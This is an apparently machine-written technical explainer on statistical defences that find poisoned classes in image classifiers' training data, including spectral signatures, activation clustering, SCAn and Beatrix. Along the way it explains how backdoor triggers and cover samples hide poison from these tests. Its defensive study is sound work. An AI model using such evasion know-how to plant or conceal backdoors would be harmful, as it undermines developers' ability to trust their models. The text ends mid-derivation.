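# Statistical tests for finding poisoned classes in a neural network's training data

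## How poisoning changes a class, and why one direction or two clusters can miss it

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a neural network learns during training. When an input contains a particular pattern, the network gives an answer that an attacker chose; on every other input it behaves normally. An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the network by poisoning the training data, which means adding altered examples to the images a developer will train on. Developers often gather images from volunteers, contractors or the open web, and rarely check each one.

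The standard example is a street-sign classifier, which *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes from earlier work. The classifier's training set contained stop signs that had a small sticker and were labeled "speed limit". The trained network classified plain stop signs correctly but classified stop signs with the sticker as speed limits. The sticker is the backdoor trigger. Speed limits are the target class, whose label the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive, and stop signs are the source class, from which the altered images came.

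Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that accuracy on held-out images cannot expose a backdoor, because the backdoor stays dormant until the trigger appears. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, tested backdoors on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes with 5,000 training images each. After they added 250 altered images, all under one label, their networks still scored 92 to 93% on clean test images, the same as a network trained on clean data, but sent between 74.2% and 99.8% of triggered test images to the target class. The altered images were only half a percent of the training set, but they made up about one in twenty of the images under that label, a concentration that a defender can try to measure.

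The defender trains the suspect network on the untrusted data, runs every training image back through the same network, and records the numbers it computes at a chosen internal layer, usually one near the output. These numbers are the image's features, also called its representation. They make each image a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where images that the network processes similarly lie close together. Tran and colleagues tried their test directly on the raw pixels and found the signal too weak. Training amplifies the signal because the trigger predicts the label so well.

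In a clean dataset, the features of all training images labelled "speed limit" form one population, spread out by differences in angle, light and background. Poisoning adds a second population, stop signs with stickers, under the same label. As Chen and colleagues put it, the network gives both groups the same answer for different reasons, and the difference should show in the features. The class is now what statisticians call a mixture, in which most points come from one distribution, a few come from another, and there is no record of which is which. The defender has to decide whether each class holds one population or two, without knowing the trigger, the target class, or whether any data is poisoned. Four of the twelve attacks that Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested in *SCR* were clean-label attacks, in which the altered images already belong to the target class and keep their true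 label. No image is mislabelled, but the class still contains both altered and unaltered images.

### Three kinds of trigger, and cover samples

How well the second population hides depends largely on what the trigger needs in order to work.

A source-agnostic trigger works on inputs from any class. An example is a sticker that makes the network classify a stop sign, a yield sign or a warning sign as a speed limit sign. Most attacks and defences up to 2020 dealt with such triggers, according to Gao and colleagues.

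A source-specific trigger works only on inputs from one or a few chosen classes. For example, the sticker makes the network classify stop signs as speed limits but does not affect yield signs. The poisoned training set contains stop signs with the sticker mislabelled as speed limits, along with signs from other classes that carry the same sticker but keep their correct labels. From these correctly labelled images, called cover samples, the network learns that the sticker alone should not change its prediction. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) described this combination and named it TaCT, for targeted contamination attack. The poison is harder to spot by eye because images with the sticker appear in several classes and are correctly labelled in most of them.

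A sample-specific trigger differs from input to input. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) uses a generator to compute a separate trigger for each image. A trigger made for one image does not work on another, and the poisoned images share no recurring pattern. In the evaluation of this attack in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), each image had a 10% chance of carrying its own trigger and a 10% chance of carrying one made for another image. The mismatched triggers have much the same effect as cover samples, because they make a trigger-like pattern alone insufficient to activate the backdoor.

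### One direction, or two clusters

The two simplest tests date from 2018. The first uses covariance, which measures whether two features rise and fall together by averaging the product of their deviations from their means. If one feature takes the values 1 and 3 on two images and another takes 10 and 14, the deviations are −1 and −2 on the first image and 1 and 2 on the second, so the covariance is (2 + 2)/2 = 2. A covariance matrix contains the covariance of every pair of features.

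Spectral signatures, the test of Tran and colleagues, uses the single direction in which a class's feature vectors vary most. The defender subtracts the class average from every feature vector, finds the top singular direction of the result (equivalently, the leading direction of the covariance matrix), and scores each image by the square of its projection on that direction. The defender then discards the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times the largest number they think could be poisoned, and trains a new network on the rest. The test is still in use. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies it to each participant's data when many parties train a model together, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code.

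Activation clustering, a test by Chen and colleagues, reduces a class's activations in the last hidden layer to a few dimensions with independent component analysis, which finds statistically independent directions. It then uses the 2-means algorithm to divide the points into two groups around two centres. Because 2-means divides every class in two, poisoned or clean, the defender needs a further criterion. One is size, since clean classes tended to split into roughly equal halves while poison formed a small cluster of its own. Another is the silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own group than to the other. A threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 seemed reasonable on Chen and colleagues' image and text data.

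### Poison off the widest direction

A short calculation shows why the first test works and when it fails. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class, and let Δ be the difference between the average features of its poisoned and clean images. The covariance of the whole class is the weighted average of the two groups' covariances plus ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ. This term adds variance ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the line joining the two averages, and none at right angles to it. If the added variance is larger than the ordinary variation in the class, the direction of greatest variance turns towards Δ.

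With ε at 5%, poison whose average lies 10 units from the clean average adds a variance of 4.75 along the direction between the two averages. If the clean images already have a variance of 20 along another direction, perhaps because of changes in lighting, that direction has the most variance, and the scores rank images by lighting.

Tran and colleagues proved that the test separates the two groups when ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. This requires a gap of about 11σ at 5% poison and more than 24σ at 1%. They did not try to find the best constant, so the test can succeed with smaller gaps, but rarer poison does have to lie farther out. In their experiments, the poison did lie far out. Adding poisoned cars to the cat class raised the largest singular value from 1,017 to 1,884, but the second only from 892 to 1,031. Even when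 they merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class to increase the variation in the clean data, the test removed every poisoned car.

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, got worse results on the same dataset. With a single-pixel trigger, the top-direction test worked from 512 poisoned images upwards and failed between 64 and 256, although 125 were enough to make the trigger work on 63% of test images. In the failing range, the test removed clean images, and the trigger worked more often on the retrained network than on a network with no defence. As in the calculation, the test failed because the direction that separated the poison had much smaller variance than the top direction. Tran and colleagues had better results with 250 poisoned images, of which their removal step left between 0 and 57 in the eight cases they list. The network had learned the trigger least well in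 the case with 57 left. Subtle triggers also make clustering harder, and *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) cites the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 as a case where poisoned and clean features do not separate well.

In a class like this, plain distance from the average is a poor guide to which points are poisoned. Mahalanobis distance corrects this by measuring in units of the natural spread along each direction. A point 6 units from the average is at Mahalanobis distance 2 along a direction with a standard deviation of 3, but at distance 12, and much more suspicious, along one with a standard deviation of 0.5. SPECTRE, a defence by Hayase and colleagues, estimates the clean covariance with robust methods, so a minority of poisoned points has little effect on the estimate. It then whitens the features, rescaling them so that clean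 images spread equally in all directions, before scoring them.

### What happens when the trigger decides alone

Rescaling helps when the poison is far away in a narrow direction, but with a source-specific trigger the poison may not be far away at all. Tang and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of this. They used GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs with 39,209 training images in 43 classes. They first asked how many source classes the altered images must come from in ordinary poisoning before the trigger works on everything.

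Poisoning 200 images from one class, 0.5% of the data, was enough to make the trigger work on many images from other classes. Each poisoned image had a small box as the trigger and the target class's label, and the attack used no cover samples. The trained network classified 99.6% of triggered images from the source class as the target. It also classified 54.6% of triggered images from all classes as the target, though it had seen the trigger only on one class of traffic sign in training. Using 2,000 poisoned images from that class raised this second rate to only 67.1%, while using 2,000 from ten classes raised it to 95.8%.

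When the trigger, a box, was pasted onto random pictures that belong to no class, the network assigned 98.7% of them to the target class. It had learned to associate the box itself with that class, largely regardless of what else the image contained. The rate was lower when a real sign was present, perhaps because the sign's own features also affected the classification. On GTSRB, without cover samples, the trigger alone was therefore nearly enough to produce the target label, whereas Chen and colleagues had supposed that a backdoored network responds to the source class and the trigger together.

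When a trigger dominates the features in this way, the poisoned images are easy to separate from the clean ones. The network computes much the same features for any image that contains the trigger, so the poisoned images cluster together, far from the clean members of the target class, which the network labels by the shape and colour of a sign. In the terms of the calculation above, Δ is large, and both a single direction and a division into two clusters find the poisoned images. Such triggers probably account for much of the early success of both tests. Tran and colleagues drew each batch of poison from one class and describe no cover samples, which are the conditions under which the trigger dominates.

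Cover images remove the shortcut. In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues used 2% attack images from one source class and 0.1% cover images (about 39). The network still misclassified 97.0% of triggered images from the source class, but only 12.1% of those from other classes. Without cover images, similar amounts of poison had sent roughly 60% of all triggered images to the target class. With 1% cover images, the rate outside the source class fell to 4.7%, and the attack on the source class remained just as effective.

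To behave like this, the network has to detect both the trigger and what the image shows. The features of a poisoned stop sign therefore depend on the same image content used for ordinary classification, and they vary from picture to picture as the features of any sign do. When Tang and colleagues plotted the target class along the two directions in which it varied most, clean and poisoned images formed separate clouds under ordinary poisoning but mingled under TaCT. To catch 95% of the classes poisoned with TaCT, activation clustering had to flag 77.5% of the clean ones as well. They argued that spectral signatures fails for the same reason, as a special case of activation clustering, but they left the result out for lack of space and so published no figure for that test.

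The plot shows only two directions out of hundreds, chosen because the class as a whole varies most along them. Clean and poisoned points that overlap there can still differ consistently along other directions. The overlap does show that the directions of greatest variation are the wrong place to look for poisoning, because ordinary variation dominates them.

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) supports the contrast between easy and hard triggers. Across ten attacks on four image datasets, simple patches and blended patterns left a large footprint in feature space, while attacks designed to reduce the separation between poisoned and clean images left a small one. These attacks were also erratic: one worked on 92.2% of CIFAR-10 test images at a poisoning rate of 0.3% but on only 30.1% at a rate of 5%. Tajalli and colleagues caution against concluding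 much from a small footprint when the backdoor barely worked. Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining difficulty to ordinary variation within a class, which can hide poison and also make clean images look unusual. In their benchmark, each of eight other detectors failed on at least one attack per dataset.

### Judging a class, and judging a test

If the second population does not stand out, the defender can still test for it by comparing the likelihoods of two explanations of the class. An explanation's likelihood is the probability it gives to the observed data. Suppose a coin lands heads 8 times in 10. A fair coin gives that exact sequence a likelihood of about 0.001, and a coin that lands heads 80% of the time gives it about 0.007, so the data support the biased coin about seven times as strongly. SCAn (Statistical Contamination Analyzer), which Tang and colleagues built in response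 to TaCT, splits the features into class identity and shared variation, then compares one population with two in the same way.

A large ratio does not prove that a class is poisoned, because real classes are never perfectly uniform and two populations nearly always fit somewhat better than one. The defender therefore checks whether the class stands out from the other classes, usually by using the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the values' distances from their own median. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the median is 3, the distances are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 97, and the MAD is 1. The standard deviation is 39, almost all of it due to the extreme value the defender wants to catch. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 puts it on the scale of a standard deviation for bell-shaped data. A class's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by this scaled MAD, or about 65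 for the value 100.

A test's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned items it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean items it flags. The items may be classes, as in the figures for activation clustering on TaCT, or single images, as in those of Yang and colleagues, so a reader has to check which are counted. If a class has 5,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, a test that flags 95 of the poisoned images and 98 of the clean ones has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 2%, but about half of the images it flags are clean.

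## Setting up: the model, the feature layer and the clean reference set

The features usually come from a network trained on the suspect data, so they can reflect a backdoor as well. Tang and colleagues compared a backdoored network with a clean one, using a target class of traffic signs that contained triggered images from two other classes. In the clean network's features, the triggered images lay well apart from the genuine members of the target class, because a network without the backdoor represents them as other kinds of sign. In the backdoored network's features, they were still separate from the genuine members, but the images from the two source classes partly overlapped because the network had learned the trigger they shared.

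A clean network can therefore expose mislabelled poison, but only in the way it exposes any labelling mistake. It is unlikely to separate the images of a clean-label attack, which differ from the rest of their class only by a pattern the network never learned to use. A defender with enough trusted data to train a clean network also has little need for the suspect data.

The infected network must also have learned its trigger well. Yang and colleagues kept only attacks that worked on more than 80% of triggered test images, and dropped three clean-label attacks from two of their three datasets for falling short of this threshold. Their detection rates therefore do not cover poison that the network learned poorly. The network's architecture mattered much less. Across four architectures, SCR's average TPR stayed above 98.9% and its average FPR below 2% on every dataset.

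Statistics from one network do not carry over to another, even when both are trained on the same data. Tang and colleagues trained 100 networks on GTSRB that differed only in their random starting weights, and estimated the within-class covariance matrix for each. The difference between two networks' matrices was typically about as large as the matrices themselves. The defender therefore has to run the clean references and the suspect images through the same trained network, and run both again after every retraining.

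### Which layer to read

A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, passes a picture through a series of layers. Each layer produces a stack of maps called channels, each of which records where a particular pattern occurs in the picture. Near the end, the network condenses the maps into a vector, and the last layer uses this vector to compute a score for each class.

SCAn uses the output of the penultimate layer, a vector of 512 numbers in Tang and colleagues' GTSRB network. Beatrix uses the channel maps of an intermediate layer and measures which channels activate together. SCR takes the maps from layer4, the last block of convolutions in the ResNet-18 network, and flattens them into one vector. If the block produces 512 maps of 4 × 4 values, the vector has 8,192 numbers.

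The longer vector keeps information about position. A ResNet averages each map, so a channel with a value of 16 at one of sixteen positions and 0 elsewhere has the same average as a channel with a value of 1 everywhere. A small trigger in one corner can therefore change part of the map a lot while barely changing the average.

The depth of the feature layer also affects how well poisoned images separate from clean ones. In *TED++*, Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images through four layers of a backdoored ResNet-18. The two groups were indistinguishable in the earliest layer. By the third layer, most of the poisoned images lay clearly outside the clean region, but in the last layer the groups came together again. A test that uses only the last layer of such a network may therefore miss the difference. This evidence comes from two-dimensional projections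 for one attack, so it does not establish which layer is best, and SCR did well with a late one.

TED++, Le and colleagues' detector, uses every layer, so there is no need to choose one. At each layer, it finds the clean reference nearest to the input among those of the class the network predicts. It records how that reference ranks by distance among the references of all classes, or the worst possible rank if the input is farther away than clean references normally are from one another. It then checks whether the sequence of ranks resembles those that clean images produce.

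Published scores are hard to compare without knowing which layer the features came from. BackdoorBench's *detection_pretrain.scan*, a public implementation of SCAn, lets the user set both the layer and the number of clean images, so two people can run SCAn on the same data and get different results.

### How much clean data, and how clean

The test estimates ordinary variation from the clean reference set. In their main experiments, Tang and colleagues used a random 10% of each dataset as SCAn's reference set, which for GTSRB is about 3,900 images. SCAn still identified the target class when they cut the share to 0.3%, or about 118 images for a dataset of GTSRB's size. They used 1,000 clean images when comparing SCAn with other detectors.

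These amounts assume few target classes. With 1% of the training set as clean data, SCAn began to miss infected classes once an attacker used eight or more triggers, each aimed at a different class. Catching attacks on 21 of GTSRB's 43 classes required 18% of the dataset as clean data.

Beatrix used 30 clean images per class and still identified the infected class with 8. Its references do not have to match the suspect images closely. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* randomly changed the brightness, contrast and colour of all 30, and Beatrix still found the infected class. Yang and colleagues tried between 3 and 50 references per class for SCR. The share of poison SCR caught levelled off at around 30 references, and adding more mainly reduced false alarms. With very few references, the threshold was unreliable because they covered too little of the variation within a class.

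Yang and colleagues also gave 30 images per class to every other method in their benchmark that needs clean data. SCAn therefore ran on CIFAR-10 with 300 reference images, compared with the 1,000 that Tang and colleagues had used. TED++ needs the least clean data, and Le and colleagues report near-perfect detection with five examples per class. Their result is for single inputs to a finished network, not for classes of training data.

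All of these figures assume that the references are clean. Some triggers are invisible, so checking each reference by eye can miss poison. Poisoned references make poison harder to detect because they widen the estimated spread along the line that separates poisoned from clean images. Suppose 17% of a class's references are poisoned and lie 10 units from the clean average. By the mixture formula given earlier, they add a variance of 0.17 × 0.83 × 100, or about 14, along that line. If the clean variance there is 1, the poison's Mahalanobis distance falls from 10 to about 2.6.

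SCAn withstood contamination of up to 17% of the references in each class, and Beatrix about 16%, or 5 images in 30. A defender without trusted images who draws references at random from the suspect data may still exceed these limits, because they apply to each class and the poisoned images are concentrated in one class. If an attacker poisons 1% of CIFAR-10, 500 altered images join the 5,000 genuine members of the target class and make up 9% of it. At 2% they make up 17%, right at the limit. At 5% they make up a third, so a random draw of 30 images from the class would contain about ten poisoned ones.

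### More dimensions than references

Thirty images per class are often too few to estimate a covariance matrix. With ten classes, for example, the defender has 300 reference vectors in a layer with 512 features. The defender subtracts each class's average from its vectors, because only the spread within classes matters. The 30 deviations in a class then sum to zero, so any 29 of them determine the last one. That leaves 29 × 10 = 290 degrees of freedom, so the deviations span at most 290 of the 512 dimensions. In the remaining directions, of which there are at least 222, the estimated variance is exactly zero.

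Such a matrix is singular, so it has no inverse. Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse to divide by the spread in each direction, which would mean dividing by zero here, and SCAn's formulas contain the same inverse. SCAn estimates its matrix with expectation-maximization (EM), an iterative method that centres each class slightly differently, but 300 vectors cannot span 512 directions however they are centred.

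Having a few more references than dimensions does not solve the problem. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, explain that the matrix then has an inverse, but inverting it greatly amplifies the estimation error. The smallest estimated variances are too small and the largest are too large. The table shows the results of applying the large-sample formula they cite to 512 features whose true variance is 1 in every direction.

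| Reference set | Degrees of freedom | Directions with zero estimated variance | Range of estimated variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% of GTSRB (118 images, 43 classes) | 75 | 437 | 0 to 13 |
| 30 per class, 10 classes | 290 | 222 | 0 to 5.4 |
| 1,000 images, 43 classes | 957 | 0 | 0.07 to 3.0 |
| 30 per class, 100 classes | 2,900 | 0 | 0.34 to 2.0 |
| 10% of GTSRB (3,921 images, 43 classes) | 3,878 | 0 | 0.41 to 1.9 |

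Even with 1,000 references, an ordinary deviation in the worst direction looks almost four times as far out as it is. More classes help, because SCAn assumes that all classes vary in the same way and pools their deviations. In the first two rows, the matrix needs repair before it can be inverted, and a defender should find out which repair their software applies.

Shrinkage, the repair that Ledoit and Wolf recommend, replaces the estimated matrix S with a weighted average:

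Σ* = ρmI + (1 − ρ)S

Here m is the average variance over all directions, and I is the identity matrix, which has equal variance in every direction and no correlations. The weight ρ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the estimation error in S. Ledoit and Wolf show how to estimate ρ from the data alone. Every direction now has a variance of at least ρm, so the inverse exists.

Shrinkage introduces bias because it also raises the variance along directions that really are narrow. The earlier example had one direction with a standard deviation of 3 and another with 0.5, so the average variance is (9 + 0.25)/2 = 4.625. With ρ at 0.3, the narrow direction's variance rises from 0.25 to 0.3 × 4.625 + 0.7 × 0.25, or about 1.56. A point 6 units out along it drops from a Mahalanobis distance of 12 to 4.8, which is still suspicious but much less so. Ledoit and Wolf choose ρ to make the matrix as accurate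 as possible overall, and that value may not be the best for exposing poison.

By contrast, a pseudo-inverse ignores deviations in the 222 empty directions, because it equals the ordinary inverse on directions with some observed spread and zero on the rest (Girard, 2009). If the poison were shifted in a random direction, the calculation would omit 43% of the squared shift on average. The variances in the remaining directions would still be badly estimated, and *De-biasing Covariance-Regularized Discriminant Analysis* (Xiong et al., 2018) describes the precision of classifiers built this way as usually low.

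The defender can also reduce the dimensions first, for example by keeping the 50 directions in which the features vary most. A 50-dimensional covariance matrix is easy to estimate with 290 degrees of freedom. But this discards the directions with little variance, where a test of the top direction can miss poison. Shrinkage seems the safest of the three repairs for this purpose, since it makes the test less sensitive in those directions but keeps all of them.

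SCR and Beatrix avoid estimating a full covariance matrix. SCR subtracts the part of each feature vector that the references can explain and assumes that the remainder has the identity matrix as its covariance, which is equivalent to shrinkage with ρ at 1. Estimating a full matrix would be even harder for Beatrix, because a layer with 512 channels yields 131,328 different channel products. Beatrix instead compares each product separately with its median and MAD over the clean images. When *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* replaced these with the mean and variance, Beatrix found five of the ten infected CIFAR-10 classes instead of all ten, while on GTSRB the main effect was more false alarms.

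Ledoit and Wolf warn that imposing a simple structure without knowing the true covariance matrix can give an estimate very different from it. But a crude estimate can still classify well. In *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, Bickel and Levina proved that, under broad conditions, a rule that ignores all correlations greatly outperforms the classical rule based on the full covariance matrix when the number of variables grows faster than the number of observations. Their result applies to two populations with known labels, which is an easier problem than finding an unlabelled minority.

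### Screening a dataset or checking single inputs

The defender's task depends on what they have. Someone with the training data can work offline, which means processing the whole dataset at once, deciding which classes are infected, and then removing images. Someone who runs a finished network for users may have to work online and judge each input as it arrives. SCR is an offline method, while SCAn and Beatrix have both modes.

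SCAn's online mode adds each new image to the class the network predicts, splits that class into two groups again, and recomputes the class's anomaly index. It flags the image if the index exceeds e² (about 7.4) and the image falls in the group with fewer clean references. The first triggered inputs form too small a group to raise the index much. Tang and colleagues estimate that SCAn needs about 50 attack images before it reliably detects further ones. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* objects that an attacker could have passed a face-recognition lock dozens of times by then. Offline use avoids this delay because all the poisoned images are present from the start.

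Beatrix compares each input with the clean references of its predicted class, so it can flag the first triggered image. The defender sets the threshold from clean images alone, for example so that 95% of them fall below it, which gives a false alarm rate of roughly 5%.

Beatrix is also much faster than SCAn. On GTSRB, with one graphics card, SCAn took 13.58 seconds per input and Beatrix about 35 microseconds. SCAn has to refit its two groups for each new input, whereas Beatrix computes its reference statistics in advance and uses features that the network computes anyway. Beatrix's time per input grows with the highest order of Gram matrix it includes, from 9 microseconds for the first order alone to 79 for nine orders.

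The SCAn figure comes from a reimplementation written for *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*. Better code might reduce it, but is unlikely to do so by a factor of several hundred thousand. The figure matters little for screening a training set, because offline SCAn tests each class only once.

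## Splitting features into class identity and shared variation

SCAn treats every feature vector r as the sum of two parts:

r = μ + ε

The identity component μ is the same for every image in a class, while the variation component ε differs from image to image. For a stop sign, μ reflects the red octagon and its lettering, and ε reflects the angle, lighting and blur of one photograph.

Tang and colleagues model both parts as random draws from normal distributions centred on zero. Each class has one μ drawn from N(0, S_μ), and each image has its own ε drawn from N(0, S_ε). The between-class covariance matrix S_μ describes how far apart the class identities lie in each direction, and the within-class covariance matrix S_ε describes how far images of one class spread around their identity. Real features rarely average zero, so the defender first subtracts the average over all classes.

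The model assumes that μ and ε are independent, so knowing what a sign is gives no information about how it was lit. It also assumes that ε has the same distribution in every class, including the clean images of the target class. A poisoned class then has two identities under one label, with the same distribution of variation around each, and SCAn's mixture test checks for this pattern.

### From face recognition to poisoned classes

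The model comes from face recognition, where two photographs of the same person can differ more than photographs of two different people. *A Unified Framework for Subspace Face Recognition* (Wang and Tang, 2004) splits the difference between two face images into three parts: an intrinsic difference between people, a transformation difference caused by, for example, expression and lighting, and noise. Two images of the same person differ only by transformation and noise, so comparing them shows the variation that is unrelated to identity.

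Wang and Tang's training set had two images each of 495 people. One pair gives almost no information about how a particular face varies, but pooling all 495 pairs gave a usable estimate of how faces vary in general. On 700 other people, comparing images directly identified 84.1% correctly. Measuring differences in units of the pooled within-person spread raised this to about 93%. When they used ordinary distance instead, accuracy fell below that of a method based on the directions of greatest overall variation.

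*Bayesian Face Revisited* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2012) applied the split to each image instead of to the difference between two images. Subtraction loses information, since the pairs (1, 2) and (11, 12) have the same difference. The paper modelled each face as μ + ε, where μ is identity and ε is variation, and compared the likelihood that two images share one μ with the likelihood that they have separate ones.

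SCAn uses this model with classes in place of people and a network's features in place of hand-designed image measurements. It has no noise term, because Tang and colleagues assume that a well-trained network has removed most of the noise.

### Estimating the two covariance matrices

The defender observes only the sums r, never μ or ε separately. SCAn estimates the two matrices from the clean reference set by alternating between the hidden parts and their covariances:

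1. Choose starting values for S_μ and S_ε. One natural choice is the covariance of the class averages and the covariance of the deviations from them.
2. For each class, compute the expected identity μ from its m feature vectors, using the current matrices.
3. Subtract this μ from each feature vector to get the expected variation, ε_j = r_j − μ.
4. Replace S_μ with the covariance of the estimated identities, and S_ε with the covariance of the estimated variations from all classes together.
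5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the matrices stop changing.

The second step looks expensive. In principle it requires stacking a class's feature vectors into one long vector and inverting the covariance matrix of the whole stack. With 90 images and 512 features, that matrix has 46,080 rows and columns. But it is made up of only two repeated blocks, S_μ + S_ε on the diagonal and S_μ everywhere else, so its inverse has a simple form too. Tang and colleagues use this to write the expected identity as

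μ = S_μ(F + mG)(r₁ + … + r_m)

where F = S_ε⁻¹ and G = −(mS_μ + S_ε)⁻¹S_μS_ε⁻¹.

The formula simplifies further. Substituting F and G gives

F + mG = [I − m(mS_μ + S_ε)⁻¹S_μ]S_ε⁻¹

The identity matrix I equals (mS_μ + S_ε)⁻¹(mS_μ + S_ε), so the bracket reduces to (mS_μ + S_ε)⁻¹S_ε. The S_ε then cancels against S_ε⁻¹, which leaves

μ = S_μ(mS_μ + S_ε)⁻¹(r₁ + … + r_m)

The largest matrix to invert now has 512 rows and columns, however many images the class contains.

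### Why the estimate falls short of the class average

Suppose there is only one feature, with S_μ = 4 and S_ε = 1. The formula then estimates a class's identity as 4/(4m + 1) times the sum of its m feature values, or 4m/(4m + 1) times their mean. With four images, the estimate is 16/17 of their mean. With one image, it is 4/5 of that image's value, so a feature value of 5 splits into an estimated identity of 4 and a variation of 1.

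A feature value can be far from zero because the class is unusual or because the individual image is. If identity has variance 4 and variation has variance 1, identity accounts on average for four fifths of a single image's deviation from zero. Averaging four images of the same class cuts the variance due to variation to 1/4, which raises identity's share to 4/4.25, or 16/17. With 100 images the fraction is 400/401, and the estimate of identity is practically the class mean.

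Here, shrinkage means moving a class's estimated identity towards the average of all classes. Statisticians also use the term for Ledoit and Wolf's correction of a covariance matrix.

The small-sample factors can also be used to check code. *Supplemental material for “Bayesian Face Revisited”* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2012) has m + 1 where SCAn's formula correctly has m. The supplement's own formula for two images agrees with SCAn's. Code that follows the misprint gives a factor of 4/9 instead of 4/5 for one image, and 16/21 instead of 16/17 for four. The error is negligible with hundreds of images per class.

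With many features, shrinkage depends on the direction and is strong where classes differ little from one another. In a direction with S_μ = 0.01 and S_ε = 1, the estimated identity from 100 images is only half their mean. Where the clean classes do not differ at all, the estimated identity is zero no matter how many images there are.

When a dataset has few classes, the estimated S_μ is zero in most directions. The identities of ten classes, measured from their common average, span at most nine directions, so on CIFAR-10 the estimated S_μ is zero in at least 503 of 512. On GTSRB, which has 43 classes, it is zero in at least 470. SCAn also uses its formula for splitting features to locate the two groups in a suspect class. If a trigger shifts images in a direction unrelated to the differences between clean classes, the formula may therefore attribute most of the shift to variation.

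This problem was smaller in face recognition. Chen, Cao and colleagues recommend training data that is wide (many people) and deep (many images of each person). Their dataset had 99,773 images of 2,995 people, and they reduced the features to 2,000 dimensions. The training data for a ten-class image classifier has plenty of depth but very little width.

### Where the procedure departs from exact EM

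Chen, Cao and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both describe their procedure as "EM-like". Exact expectation-maximization would also account for the uncertainty in each estimated identity. *A Double Joint Bayesian Approach for J-Vector Based Text-dependent Speaker Verification* gives the full expression for a related model of voices. There, the expected value of μμᵀ is the estimate of μ times its own transpose, plus the covariance of the remaining uncertainty. SCAn's fourth step leaves out this covariance.

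In the one-feature example with four images per class, the estimated identities have a variance of 64/17, or about 3.76, and the remaining uncertainty about each identity has a variance of 4/17. Exact EM adds the two variances and recovers the true value of 4, while the EM-like update returns about 3.76.

With an unlimited number of classes, repeating the EM-like update brings S_μ to about 3.86 and S_ε to about 0.76, which underestimates the shared variation by about a quarter. The relative error in S_ε is roughly 1/m, where m is the number of images per class. It is about 3% with 30 references per class, but about a third when 118 references cover 43 classes. Repeated updates can also erase weak class differences. With four images per class and true values of S_μ = 0.1 and S_ε = 1, they drive S_μ to zero even when they start from the true values.

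Results with the shortcut are mixed. On faces, Chen, Cao and colleagues started the procedure from four combinations of random and data-based matrices and reached 89.3 to 89.4% accuracy every time. Using the between-class and within-class covariances without any updates gave 87.8%. Wang, Xu and Ou (2016), in *Joint Bayesian Gaussian discriminant analysis for speaker verification*, found that the approximate updates diverged on their voice recordings, while exact EM converged. Part of the reason may be that they had only about ten recordings per speaker, while the face dataset had about 33 images per person.

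The missing term, S_μ(mS_μ + S_ε)⁻¹S_ε, belongs in the updates of both matrices. Adding it takes little extra compute because the defender has already computed the inverse. A defender who cannot change the software can at least compare its S_ε with the plain within-class covariance. The two should be close when each class has 30 or more images.

### What pooling gains

A defender who looks at one class alone and finds a direction with a variance of 15 cannot tell whether the class is naturally diverse or contains two populations. If classes normally vary alike, and the other classes have a variance of about 1 in that direction, the class is much more likely to contain two populations.

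An attacker can change a class's own variance far more than the variance pooled across classes. In the earlier example of contaminated references, poison raised the class's variance from 1 to about 15, which cut the poison's Mahalanobis distance from 10 to 2.6. If the defender instead pools the deviations of 43 equally sized classes and only this one is poisoned, the variance rises to just 1.33 and the distance falls only to 8.7. With ten classes, the distance falls to 6.4. Pooling therefore limits the damage when a few poisoned images get into the reference set.

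SCAn's main idea is to split features into class identity and shared variation. Tang and colleagues observed that TaCT changes the distribution of features in the target class but hardly changes the distribution across all classes. They also tried to evade their own test with an automated search that adjusted the trigger to lower the target class's score. After 10,000 rounds and a month of computing on two graphics cards, the score had not fallen meaningfully. This is modest evidence of robustness, because they tried only one search method and it had to retrain a network in every round.

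### Do all classes vary alike?

Pooling helps only if the classes vary in the same ways. This is plausible for faces, because anyone can smile or turn their head, and for traffic signs, which are flat, rigid objects seen from the road in the same range of weather. Tang and colleagues designed SCAn for tasks like these.

The assumption that every class varies in the same way is more doubtful for general objects. A cat can curl up or stretch out, while a truck keeps its shape, and dogs appear against more varied backgrounds than ships. Some classes are also broader than others. SCAn nevertheless gave the target class by far the highest score on ILSVRC2012, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs of general objects, so the test can work even when the assumption doesn't hold exactly.

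Even faces do not fit this model perfectly. On MegaFace, a dataset of more than 600,000 people, Tang and colleagues found that classes with both baby and adult pictures of the same person scored higher than other clean classes, though well below the infected ones. Lu and Tang (2014) argue that a single normal distribution is too simple to describe real variation in pose, lighting, ageing, make-up and hairstyle, and that Chen, Cao and colleagues left this problem unsolved.

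A defender can test the assumption by comparing each class's covariance matrix Σ_i with the pooled matrix Σ. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, provide a suitable score. They first rescale the features so that the pooled variance is 1 in every direction, and then calculate how far the class departs from this:

A = Σ^(−1/2)(Σ_i − Σ)Σ^(−1/2)

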